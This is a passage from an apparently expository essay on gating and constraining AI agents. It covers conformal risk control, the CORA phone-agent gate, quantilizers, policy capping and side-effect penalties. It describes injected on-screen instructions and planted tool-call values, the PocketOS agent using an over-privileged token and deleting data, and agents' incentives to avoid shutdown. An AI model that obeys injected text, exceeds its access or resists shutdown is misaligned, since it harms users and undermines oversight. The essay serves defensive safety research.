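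The rule has three conditions. The first is *monotonicity*, which means that raising the threshold must never lower the loss. This holds here because a higher threshold lets more actions run. The second is that the most cautious setting must meet the budget, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states for its own use of the method. A gate that stops every action meets the budget if stopping is harmless. This condition can fail if the server's disk is nearly full and the loss also counts the records that a full disk would destroy.

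The third condition is *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the past and new cases wouldn't change their joint probability. If someone shuffled the next action in among the 999 old ones, each of the 1,000 would be equally likely to be the new one. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but consecutive actions in an episode usually aren't, since an agent tends to list a folder before deleting it. Changed conditions and attacks can also break the assumption.

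The loss can cover more than a single action. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the harm in a whole episode, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies a generalized form of it to an agent's departure from a reference policy.

### Why the limit holds

To see why the rule works, suppose an engineer already knows whether the next action is harmful, and so can calibrate on all 1,000 actions and pick the highest threshold that lets at most ten harmful ones through. That threshold depends on which actions are included but not on their order. Because the actions are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is harmful and gets through is at most 1%.

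The real engineer doesn't know the new action's outcome and allows at most nine harmful actions among the other 999. Even if the new action is harmful and runs, at most ten harmful actions among the 1,000 get through, so the real threshold is never higher than the imaginary one. A lower threshold can't let more harm through, so the chance that the new action is harmful and runs is also at most 1%.

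Nothing in this argument depends on whether the scores are any good. A gate that scored actions at random would meet the budget too.

However, the 1% is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as new cases, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so a particular gate can exceed it. Among gates calibrated on 999 independent actions, with no tied scores and plenty of harmful cases, about 46% would have a true rate of harm above 1%, and about 7% would have one above 1.5%.

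An engineer who will install only one gate may want a stricter rule. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that bounds, with a chosen level of confidence, the rate at which that particular gate lets harmful actions through. At 95% confidence, the gate may let through only four harmful actions among the 999, instead of nine, and a 1% limit requires about 300 labeled cases even if none of them is harmful.

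### CORA, a gate for agents that use phones

In *CORA* (April 2026), Feng, Du and colleagues built a gate of this kind for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. The gate doesn't change the agent. Before each action runs, a model called the Guardian gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and conformal risk control sets the threshold. Their proof leaves out the comparison with the imaginary engineer's threshold, but the original theorem covers their rule.

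The Guardian is a phone-control model with nine billion parameters and a small added component that outputs the score. Feng and colleagues trained it on 1,588 labeled steps and gave harmful ones three times the weight. Its score depends on the action as well as the screen, because the same screen may show both "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer". When Feng and colleagues removed the action from the input and kept the threshold at 0.5, the share of actions the Guardian stopped rose from 14.2% to 19.5%.

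Stopped actions go to a second model, the Diagnostician, trained on 502 examples. It writes a short explanation, names the type of risk and chooses one of three responses. It can *abort* if the user's request is itself harmful, ask the user to *confirm* if text on the screen seems to be steering the agent, or have the agent *reflect* and try again if the agent has probably made a mistake.

Both models also receive the user's goal in a frozen form, which Feng and colleagues call Goal-Lock. The models treat everything on the screen as evidence and never as an instruction, so a pop-up that tells the agent to open a link can't change the task. At a threshold of 0.7, harmful actions that ran made up 1.3% of all proposed actions with Goal-Lock and 5.6% without it.

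They tested the gate on 1,075 held-out actions with a budget of 5%. The calibrated threshold was 0.952. The gate let 90% of the actions run, and 2.4% of all actions were both harmful and executed. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 also stayed within the budget, with less harm and slightly fewer actions executed. Calibration helped establish how high the engineer could set the threshold within the budget, but it didn't make the gate safer here.

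With the Diagnostician included, harm rose to 5.7%, above the budget. The guarantee covers only what the Guardian lets through, and the Diagnostician can release actions that the Guardian stopped. The Guardian stopped 108 actions. Adding the Diagnostician increased the number of executed actions by 36 and the number of harmful executed actions by 35. If both counts cover the same actions, as they seem to, nearly everything the Diagnostician released was harmful. Replacing the Diagnostician with a simple rule led to even more harm, 8.8%. An engineer who wants the whole system to meet the budget has to calibrate all of it, including the Diagnostician.

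### Results on Phone-Harm

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, *Phone-Harm*, with 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. The harmful tasks cover 29 apps and are split equally among misuse by the user, misleading content on the screen, and mistakes by the agent. In one, the user asks the agent to share a document called "password" through a public link. In another, the agent reaches a button that makes a purchase with a single tap.

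Each step's harm label depends only on the goal, the current screen and the proposed action. This makes a step easy to judge, but it leaves out harm that nobody could foresee from the screen. A judge working this way might well have approved the PocketOS deletion if it looked like a change to the test environment.

The table gives results for the harmful tasks. AutoGLM is the phone agent that CORA and the two simpler gates supervise.

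| System | Steps executed | Harmful and executed, out of all steps | Harmful, out of executed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no gate | 37.5% | 0.40% | 0.34% |
| AutoGLM, no gate | 44.4% | 3.58% | 6.42% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 47.5% | 24.37% | 22.59% |
| AutoGLM with a model as critic | 46.5% | 4.30% | 7.97% |
| CORA | 79.8% | 4.37% | 5.34% |

CORA executed far more steps than plain AutoGLM. Harm rose as a share of all steps but fell as a share of executed steps. Feng and colleagues call the first column the "Goal Achievement Rate", but their definition counts executed steps, not completed tasks.

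Some of these figures can't be right as defined. The last column divides the number of harmful executed steps by a smaller total than the previous column does, so its values should never be lower, but they are for GPT-5 mini and the keyword rules. It is also odd that the keyword rules raise harm from 3.6% to 24.4%, since they can only block actions. The comparison between systems is therefore weak evidence. Phone-Harm also comes from a different source than the calibration data, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it.

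The evidence on task completion comes from 20 harmless tasks in another benchmark, AndroidWorld. CORA completed eight, AutoGLM alone six and GPT-5 mini eleven. The two-task difference between CORA and AutoGLM could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the gate made the agent less capable.

How often CORA interrupted depended heavily on the test. It called the Diagnostician on 19.2% of steps in the harmful tasks and only 0.4% in the harmless ones, which is how a gate should behave. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. The model acting as a critic caught 29% of the risky cases and flagged 10% of the safe ones.

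### Harm among proposed actions and among executed actions

Feng and colleagues write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to at most 1% of autonomous actions on average. Their formula promises something weaker. It bounds the *joint* rate, the probability that a proposed action is harmful and also runs. Most people would take the sentence to mean the *conditional* rate, the probability that an action is harmful given that it ran. The two are related by

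$$\mathbb{P}[\text{harmful}\mid\text{executed}]=\frac{\mathbb{P}[\text{harmful and executed}]}{\mathbb{P}[\text{executed}]}.$$

If the agent proposes 1,000 actions, a 1% joint limit allows ten harmful ones to run. If the gate lets only 200 actions run, those ten are 5% of what the agent did. In CORA's test on held-out actions, the difference was small (2.4% of proposed actions against 2.7% of those that ran) because the gate let nine out of ten actions run. The difference grows as a gate becomes stricter.

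The joint limit also rewards an agent for making bad proposals. If the agent had proposed only the 200 actions that ran, the same 1% limit would have allowed two of them to be harmful. Proposing 800 more actions that the gate stops raises that allowance from two to ten.

In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) recommend the joint rate when there is a fixed limit on total harm, however many cases go ahead, and the conditional rate when only low-risk cases should go ahead. An insurer who pays for the storage agent's mistakes might care about the joint rate, since it determines the expected number of losses per thousand proposals. A file owner who learns that the agent has just deleted a folder will care about the conditional rate.

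An engineer can't put the conditional rate directly into the conformal rule, because the rate isn't monotone in the threshold. Suppose the action with the lowest score is harmful. A threshold that lets only this action run has a conditional rate of 100%, while a higher threshold that also admits 99 harmless actions has a rate of 1%. The last step of the proof then fails, because it relies on a lower threshold never increasing the risk. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed that the true risk can then exceed the budget by almost any amount.

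Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, repairs the guarantee with a correction whose size depends on how far the threshold moves when one case is removed from the data. The guarantee for the conditional rate therefore depends on the quality of the scores. The threshold hardly moves if the scores rank cases well, because the error rate then crosses the budget at a clear point. With poor ranking, the error rate can hover around the budget over a long range of thresholds, so removing a single case can shift the threshold a long way. In an image recognition test with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. Angelopoulos estimated it by resampling the data, but has not yet proved that this estimate is reliable.

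### Limiting violations among accepted outputs

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, sets its limit on the conditional rate from the start, and does so for each prompt separately. It needs no collection of past cases. The language model answers the same prompt again and again, and an automatic verifier marks each answer as valid or not. After $n$ answers the method knows the observed rate of violations $\hat R_n$ and a margin of error

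$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. If $\hat R_n+r_n$ is within the budget, the prompt is *feasible* and the user gets the next answer. If $\hat R_n-r_n$ is above the budget, the prompt is *infeasible* and the user gets none. If neither happens before the samples run out, the prompt is *undecided* and the user again gets none. The margin is wide enough to allow for checking after every answer.

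The experiments used a budget of 40%, at most 40 answers per prompt and $\delta=0.05$. The method accepted all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found no violations among the accepted answers.

A 40% limit is of little use for an agent that deletes files, but lowering it quickly increases the number of answers needed. By the formula, a 40% limit requires at least 17 valid answers in a row, and a 1% limit requires about 32,000. At 1%, the storage agent would have to propose an action for the same folder about 32,000 times, and the verifier would have to judge every proposal harmless, before the agent could delete anything. The published averages also don't fit the formula. Easy questions took 9.3 answers on average, but the rule as written requires at least 17.

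The paper calls a prompt intrinsically infeasible when the model's own violation rate is above the budget. Such a prompt is infeasible for this method because the method returns a fresh, unchecked answer. A gate that can tell good outputs from bad ones could still meet the budget by letting only the good ones through.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much such a gate must stop. Let $\mu$ be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, $\alpha$ the limit among executed actions and $p$ the share that the gate executes. The executed actions contain at most $\alpha p$ of harm, and the stopped ones at most $1-p$, which happens if all of them are harmful. So $\mu\le\alpha p+1-p$, and the share stopped must satisfy

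$$1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If 10% of the storage agent's proposals are harmful and the limit is 1% of the proposals the gate allows, even a gate with perfect scores must stop 9.1% of all proposals.

If the scores are uninformative, a gate can meet this limit only by stopping every action, because when it stops actions at random, 10% of those that run are still harmful. The gate can meet the joint limit, however, by running one action in ten, chosen at random. This lowers the joint rate to 1% without making the actions that run any safer.

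Conditional limits are often unachievable in practice. Kotte tried 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and budget on tasks such as answering questions and extracting data from text. At the stricter budgets, the best of three statistical tests could certify 80 of them. On most tasks, the models erred far more often than the budget allowed, so Kotte recommends measuring the base error rate before calibrating.

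### When a valid threshold is useless

If 60 of the engineer's 999 labeled actions are harmful and the joint budget is 1%, the rule sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score among the harmful ones, regardless of the scores' values.

| Quality of the scores | Harmless actions executed (of 939) | Harmful actions executed (of 60) | Harmful share of executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harmful action scores above every harmless one | 939 | 9 | 0.9% |
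| Random | about 154 | 9 | about 5.5% |

Both gates are valid. The random one stops about 84% of the agent's proposed actions, and those it allows are almost as risky as the agent's proposals in general, so users would probably switch it off.

Even with perfect scores, nine of the 60 harmful actions ran, although a lower threshold would have stopped them all without blocking any more harmless actions. The rule picks the highest threshold within the budget, so it uses the whole budget even when this lets no more harmless actions run. If there is a clear gap between the harmless and harmful scores, an engineer can set the threshold there, and the guarantee still holds if that threshold is below the calibrated one.

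Rahman and colleagues measured how poor scores affect a gate on tool calls. The gate checks individual fields, such as an email's recipient or the account for a payment, to block values that an attacker has planted in a web page or message. They replayed recorded runs of six language models with a budget of 2%. They measured the quality of each score by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad field scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A random score has an AUC of 0.5.

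| What the score compares | AUC | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with untrusted text, after removal of the attacker's exact words | 0.39 | 84% |
| Similarity to untrusted text, minus similarity to the user's request | 0.74 | 77% |
| The field with and without the attack | 0.76 | 38% |

With each of these scores, at most 0.06% of the recipient and account fields were both corrupted and allowed through. The gate stayed well within its budget even when its score was worse than random, but it did so by interfering with most of the harmless fields. The score in the last row needs a second run without the attack, which isn't available in real use.

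In a separate comparison on the same kind of recordings, agents without any defense completed 35% of their tasks. They completed 10% when the gate rejected every call that contained a flagged field, and 25% when it replaced the flagged value with a trusted one. Much of the loss therefore came from how the gate handled flagged calls.

The second and third rows have almost the same AUC, but one gate interferes with twice as many harmless fields as the other. AUC averages over all pairs of good and bad cases, while the performance of a gate with a small budget depends on the few bad cases that look safest. In the engineer's data, it depends on how many harmless actions score below the tenth-lowest harmful one. If ten harmful deletions score lower than most routine ones, the gate has to stop most of the routine deletions too, however well it recognizes the other 50 harmful ones.

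## Limiting departure from behaviour known to be safe

A gate with poor risk scores has to block most of what an agent proposes. Other researchers replace risk scores with a reference policy, such as the habits of engineers who have deleted files from a server by hand for years. They limit how much more often a new policy may take any given action than the reference policy does. If the engineers have rarely lost a needed file, an agent that acts much as they do should rarely lose one either.

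This approach relies on probabilities that an agent can in principle compute. The storage agent can't tell which programs will need a folder next quarter, but it can compute how likely it is to delete the folder, because a language model assigns a probability to everything it might write. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that if the environment stays the same, future cases differ from past ones only because the agent's policy has changed. Engineers can therefore use the records of a policy they have run to estimate the risk of one they haven't.

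### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an early version of this idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's actions by expected reward and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the relative probabilities they have under the reference policy. With $q=1$, it imitates the reference policy. As $q$ approaches zero, its choices narrow to the action with the highest expected reward among those the reference policy ever takes.

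Suppose the engineers ask the owner about 90% of folders, archive 9% and delete 1%. With the rewards and risks from the first example, they earn 5.32 per folder on average and lose a needed file 0.175% of the time. The folders they archive or delete make up the highest-reward tenth of their choices. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ samples from that tenth, so it archives 90% of the time and deletes 10%. It earns 8.2 per folder on average with a risk of 0.85%, while always deleting would earn 10 with a risk of 4%.

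The proof of the general bound is short. Let $D(a)$ be the reference's probability of taking action $a$, $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's, and $c(a)\ge 0$ the expected harm. Actions in the best fraction have $Q(a)=D(a)/q$, except that one on the boundary may have less, and all other actions have $Q(a)=0$. So

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

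In the example, this guarantees a risk of at most 1.75%. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows $c$ or has thought of the harm in question, whereas a chance constraint or a calibrated gate covers only violations that somebody has defined. If the engineers leak confidential data in one case in 10,000, the quantilizer does so in at most one in 1,000.

Taylor also proved that no other policy earns more expected reward without making some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the reward doesn't give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent that maximizes such a score tends to take the same action every time. If the reference takes that action once in 1,000 cases, the harm from that action can become 1,000 times as frequent.

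The bound assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. But engineers who ask owners about folders may also hear about security problems, a benefit that the reward leaves out. The quantilizer in the example never asks, so it would miss this benefit. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

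Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained on that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the fully optimized agents on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in hopping, with $q=0.01$. In pinball, the one task where the theory gives a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers learned from recorded runs, and the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

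Choosing $q$ is also difficult. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks how anyone would estimate the reference's expected harm or decide what risk is acceptable, and warns that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

### Capping the likelihood ratio

*Conformal Policy Control* uses data to decide how far the agent may depart from the reference. It begins with an optimized policy $\pi_t$, which developers can train by any method. An action's *likelihood ratio* is its probability under $\pi_t$ divided by its probability under the reference $\pi_0$. The method caps this ratio at a number $\beta$:

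$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a)\propto\min\bigl(\pi_t(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\bigr).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the optimized storage agent asks 10% of the time, archives 20% and deletes 70%. With a cap of 5, deletion is reduced to $5\times0.01=0.05$. Asking and archiving are below their caps, so they stay at 0.10 and 0.20. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.35, gives about 0.29 for asking, 0.57 for archiving and 0.14 for deleting.

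| Policy | Ask | Archive | Delete | Expected reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% | 5.32 | 0.175% |
| Optimized | 10% | 20% | 70% | 9.10 | 2.91% |
| Optimized, with a cap of 5 | 29% | 57% | 14% | 7.43 | 0.89% |
| Quantilizer with $q=0.1$ | 0% | 90% | 10% | 8.20 | 0.85% |

Because the probabilities are rescaled after the cap of five is applied, deletion ends up about 14 times as likely as under the reference. The quantilizer's proof still applies with 14.3 in place of $1/q$, so any harm that nobody thought to label is at most 14.3 times as frequent as under the reference. The quantilizer gets more reward here, even though it makes no action more than ten times as likely as under the reference. However, it has to rank the reference's actions by expected reward, while the cap needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign.

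With billions of possible outputs, an agent can't add up all the capped probabilities to rescale them. It can use *rejection sampling* instead. It draws an action from the optimized policy, keeps it with probability $\min(1,\beta\pi_0(a)/\pi_t(a))$, and otherwise draws again. In the example, it always keeps a decision to ask or archive, but it keeps a decision to delete only one time in 14. It needs an average of about 2.9 draws per accepted action, and it never runs the rejected ones. When the cap is low, drawing from the reference policy and rejecting some of those actions takes fewer draws.

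### Choosing the cap from past cases

The engineers have records from the reference policy, which asked far more often than the new policy will. They correct for this by weighting each case by $w_i$, the probability of its action under the capped policy divided by its probability under the reference. Suppose that of 1,000 records, 900 are questions, 90 are archived folders and 10 are deletions. With a cap of 5, each question counts as 0.32 of a case, each archived folder as 6.3 and each deletion as 14.3. The ten recorded deletions therefore represent the 143 that the new policy would make in 1,000 cases.

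A cap passes if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,l_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha,$$

where $l_i$ is the loss in case $i$, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the risk budget. As in standard conformal risk control, the rule assumes that the next case turns out as badly as possible. Here it also gives that case $w_{\max}$, the largest weight any case could have.

This allowance can exceed the risk budget by itself. In the example, the next case alone contributes $14.3/1014.3$, or 1.4%, so a cap of 5 fails a 1% budget even if none of the 1,000 recorded actions lost a file. Passing would take more than 1,400 records if none showed a loss, and about 12,400 if losses occurred at their true rates, even though the capped policy's true risk is only 0.89%. With a small budget and a short record, the new policy has to stay close to the reference.

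### The optimizer's curse

If an agent estimates the risk of many candidate policies and picks the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate tends to be too low, because the selection favors policies whose risk was underestimated by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option that looks best will turn out worse than estimated on average, even if every individual estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example in which three options are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options the average error rises to 1.54.

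For risk, the lowest estimate is too low by the same amount. Suppose ten policies each have a true risk of 2%, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest estimate then averages about 1.2%. If the limit is 1.5%, there is an 82% chance that at least one policy appears to meet it, although none does.

Real differences between the options weaken the effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the original 0.22, for three options one standard deviation apart. Errors that rise and fall together also weaken the effect, which helps when the engineers evaluate every candidate on the same records. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability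 distributions would come from.

*Conformal Policy Control* deals with the curse by restricting the search. The candidates differ only in their cap, so they lie on a single path from the reference to the optimized policy. The search starts at the lowest cap and stops as soon as one fails the test. A lucky estimate for a much bolder policy can't rescue it, because the search never gets that far. Luck can still carry the search somewhat too far along the path, and the guarantee for the chosen policy includes a term for this:

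$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the next case, and $\varepsilon$ is roughly the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case in the data replaces another. This term matters most for small budgets. If the largest loss is 1 and the cap typically changes by 1%, a budget of 20% gives a bound of 20.8%, but a budget of 1% gives a bound of almost 2%. The theorem also requires exact weights, but these take too long to compute after several rounds of updates, so the experiments use approximations.

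### Tests on questions, data and sequences

One of the three main experiments tests the paper's extension of conformal risk control to losses that aren't monotone, and it doesn't cap a policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 4,851 medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and a filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average loss stayed at or below the target at all 20 levels tested, from 0.5% to 10%. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods.

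Another experiment applied the cap to the choice of training data. A program began with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time, preferring those it was least certain about. The datasets described a robot arm, noise from aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers artificially marked unusual records as likely to violate a constraint. With a cap of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while prediction errors fell. In some cases, errors were lower than without a cap.

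The remaining experiment used a tiny language model with 14 million parameters. It proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a simplified version of protein design in which some symbols are not allowed to follow others. The researchers trained the reference policy on results from an earlier search and improved the model over 20 rounds. Without a cap, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. With a cap, the method controlled that share, and budgets above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no cap.

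A supplementary test on a two-dimensional optimization problem had a budget of 40%. The method stayed below the budget at all three settings, while a standard optimizer that learns the constraint during the search exceeded the budget at all three.

These results show that the cap can work over repeated updates, but most of the budgets are far too large for an agent with access to a company's files. In these tasks, a violation mostly wastes a trial or produces poor data, so caution can improve performance. Caution doesn't help the storage agent in this way, because avoiding a risky deletion frees no extra space.

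### What a reference policy cannot provide

There may be no safe policy to start from. *Conformal Policy Control* argues that any existing policy will do if its risk is within the budget, and that people who know little can set a loose budget. That is reasonable for a budget of 20%, but to show with 95% confidence that a reference policy's risk is below 0.01%, engineers need about 30,000 independent cases without a violation.

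The reference may also be safe because of information that the new policy lacks. Suppose the engineers delete 1% of folders, but only after a colleague tells them the project is over. An agent that sees only the directory listing could also delete 1% of folders but lose far more files. Reweighting can't detect this if the records omit the colleague's message. An older version of the same agent is a better reference in this respect because it works from the same inputs.

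The cap also rules out useful actions that the reference never takes, since any multiple of zero is zero. If the engineers have never used a tool that takes a snapshot before each deletion, the agent can't use it under any cap, even though it may be the safest option. The method does let each capped policy become the reference for the next round, so rare actions can gradually become common.

Each such update could also make the policy worse. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) plans a whole schedule of updates and limits the expected number that perform worse than the policy they replace. Noisier improvements require longer waits between updates. In the paper's model, dividing the limit by a fixed factor adds only a fixed amount to the wait. However, the model assumes that later versions are better on average.

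A language-model agent also may not have access to its own action probabilities. A model that reasons before acting can arrive at the same command through countless different texts, and the command's probability is the sum over all of them. The paper suggests estimating likelihoods that are too hard to compute, but acknowledges that errors in the estimated ratios invalidate the guarantee. Engineers could instead compare the probabilities of the complete text, including the reasoning. These can be computed exactly, but their ratio is a product over hundreds or thousands of words and can become enormous.

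Long tasks have the same problem. If a policy may make each action up to 1.2 times as likely as the reference does, a particular sequence of 50 actions can become $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100, times as likely. If the reference causes a disaster in one episode in a million, the bound for the new policy is 0.9%. If it causes one in 10,000 episodes, the bound is 91%, which is almost useless. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. Engineers can also cap the ratio for the whole episode, but a cap of 5 over 50 steps allows an average increase of only about 3% per step.

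## Caution without a stated probability

Quantilizers and capped policies can limit harms that nobody has defined, but only if engineers have a safe policy to start from. The other methods described so far need a definition of harm. Some researchers think defining harm is the hard part, and that a risk budget is of little use without a definition.

A 1% limit on the chance of losing needed files, for example, does not stop the storage agent from canceling a colleague's backup job or filling an archive that another team pays for. The engineer could add these harms to the constraint, but the next task would involve others.

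Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting unrelated files. They want to discourage such damage without defining a separate penalty for every possible disruption. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, don't rely on constraints, because designers may be unable to specify all the relevant ones. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the same problem in coding agents "harmful success". The agent completes an ordinary task but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. The user sees that the task is done and may not notice the damage.

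People who take this view rely instead on measures of how much an agent changes its environment, rules about what it can undo, permission, and trained judgment.

### Keeping other states within reach

An impact measure penalizes an agent for closing off options. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the early work, justifies this penalty on the grounds that it may be hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, but easier to make sure the right goal can still be pursued later. If the storage agent archives a folder it should have left alone, the engineer can restore the folder, whatever it contained.

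Krakovna and colleagues start with how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount of at most 1. The reachability $R$ is 1 if the agent is already in $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. *Relative reachability* compares the current state $x$ with a *baseline* state $b$. If there are $n$ possible states, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all of them:

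$$D(x,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\ R(b;y)-R(x;y)\}.$$

The agent then maximizes its task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty.

In the storage agent's case, a folder can be on the disk, in the archive or deleted. Suppose the agent can move it between disk and archive, or delete it from either place, in one step, and that $\gamma_r=0.9$. The baseline is a folder left on the disk.

| Result | Reachability of "on disk" | Reachability of "in archive" | Reachability of "gone" | Penalty |
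|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left on disk | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Archived | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

Deleting earns a reward of 10, archiving 8 and asking the owner 5. If asking leaves the folder on the disk for the moment, the agent archives it for any $\beta$ between about 3.3 and 90. Nobody has to specify that losing files is bad or estimate how often people need lost files.

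The penalty is also the same for payroll records and forgotten test output, because the measure contains no information about what people value. The task reward has to make up for this. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase, so the small gain from a shorter path shouldn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

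A simpler measure, how hard it is to get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change. An agent that has broken one vase then has no reason to avoid breaking the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability is better because its penalty grows with the number of states the agent can no longer reach, but it only partly solves the problem. If the storage agent manages several folders and $\gamma_r=1$, deleting the first makes two-thirds of all combined states unreachable. Deleting the second removes another two-ninths, and the third another two twenty-sevenths, so each deletion adds only a third as much penalty as the one before it.

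The result also depends on what counts as a state. If the description of the server records where files are but not who has read them, publishing a confidential folder has no penalty. Whoever writes the description therefore still has to anticipate some harms when choosing what to include.

### What to compare the result with

Different baselines give the agent different bad incentives. If the baseline is the *starting state*, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that have nothing to do with it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats it. A storage agent with this baseline could have a reason to stop colleagues from deleting their own files.

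The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer would eat the sushi in that case too, so the agent doesn't interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so if the measure penalizes the difference, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

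Under the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the agent compares the result of its last action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step. It is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by restoring the bad outcome afterwards.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the storage agent schedules a script to delete a folder tonight, the folder is still there one step later. When the script runs, the deletion is also part of the baseline, so the agent gets no penalty. The remedy is to simulate the agent doing nothing further, with and without the scheduled script, and compare the outcomes. The agent is then penalized when it schedules the script.

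Even with this remedy, an agent that has scheduled the script by mistake has no incentive to cancel it. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding incentives to offset. People want the agent to undo its mistakes but not the rescue of the vase, and the baseline doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Attainable utility preservation

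Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a set of *auxiliary* reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which represent other goals that the agent might have had. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect to collect under goal $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

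and the agent maximizes

$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The scale is usually the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. If each folder has its own auxiliary goal, such as keeping that folder on the disk, every deletion adds the same amount to the unscaled penalty.

The absolute value bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for becoming more able to achieve other goals as well as less able. Turner and colleagues penalize increases because they want people to be able to correct the agent. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. The same reasoning applies to access. When the PocketOS agent found a token with more power than its task needed, it gained the ability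 to do many things on Railway's servers. Attainable utility preservation could have penalized the agent for picking up the token, while relative reachability would have penalized it only for the deletion.

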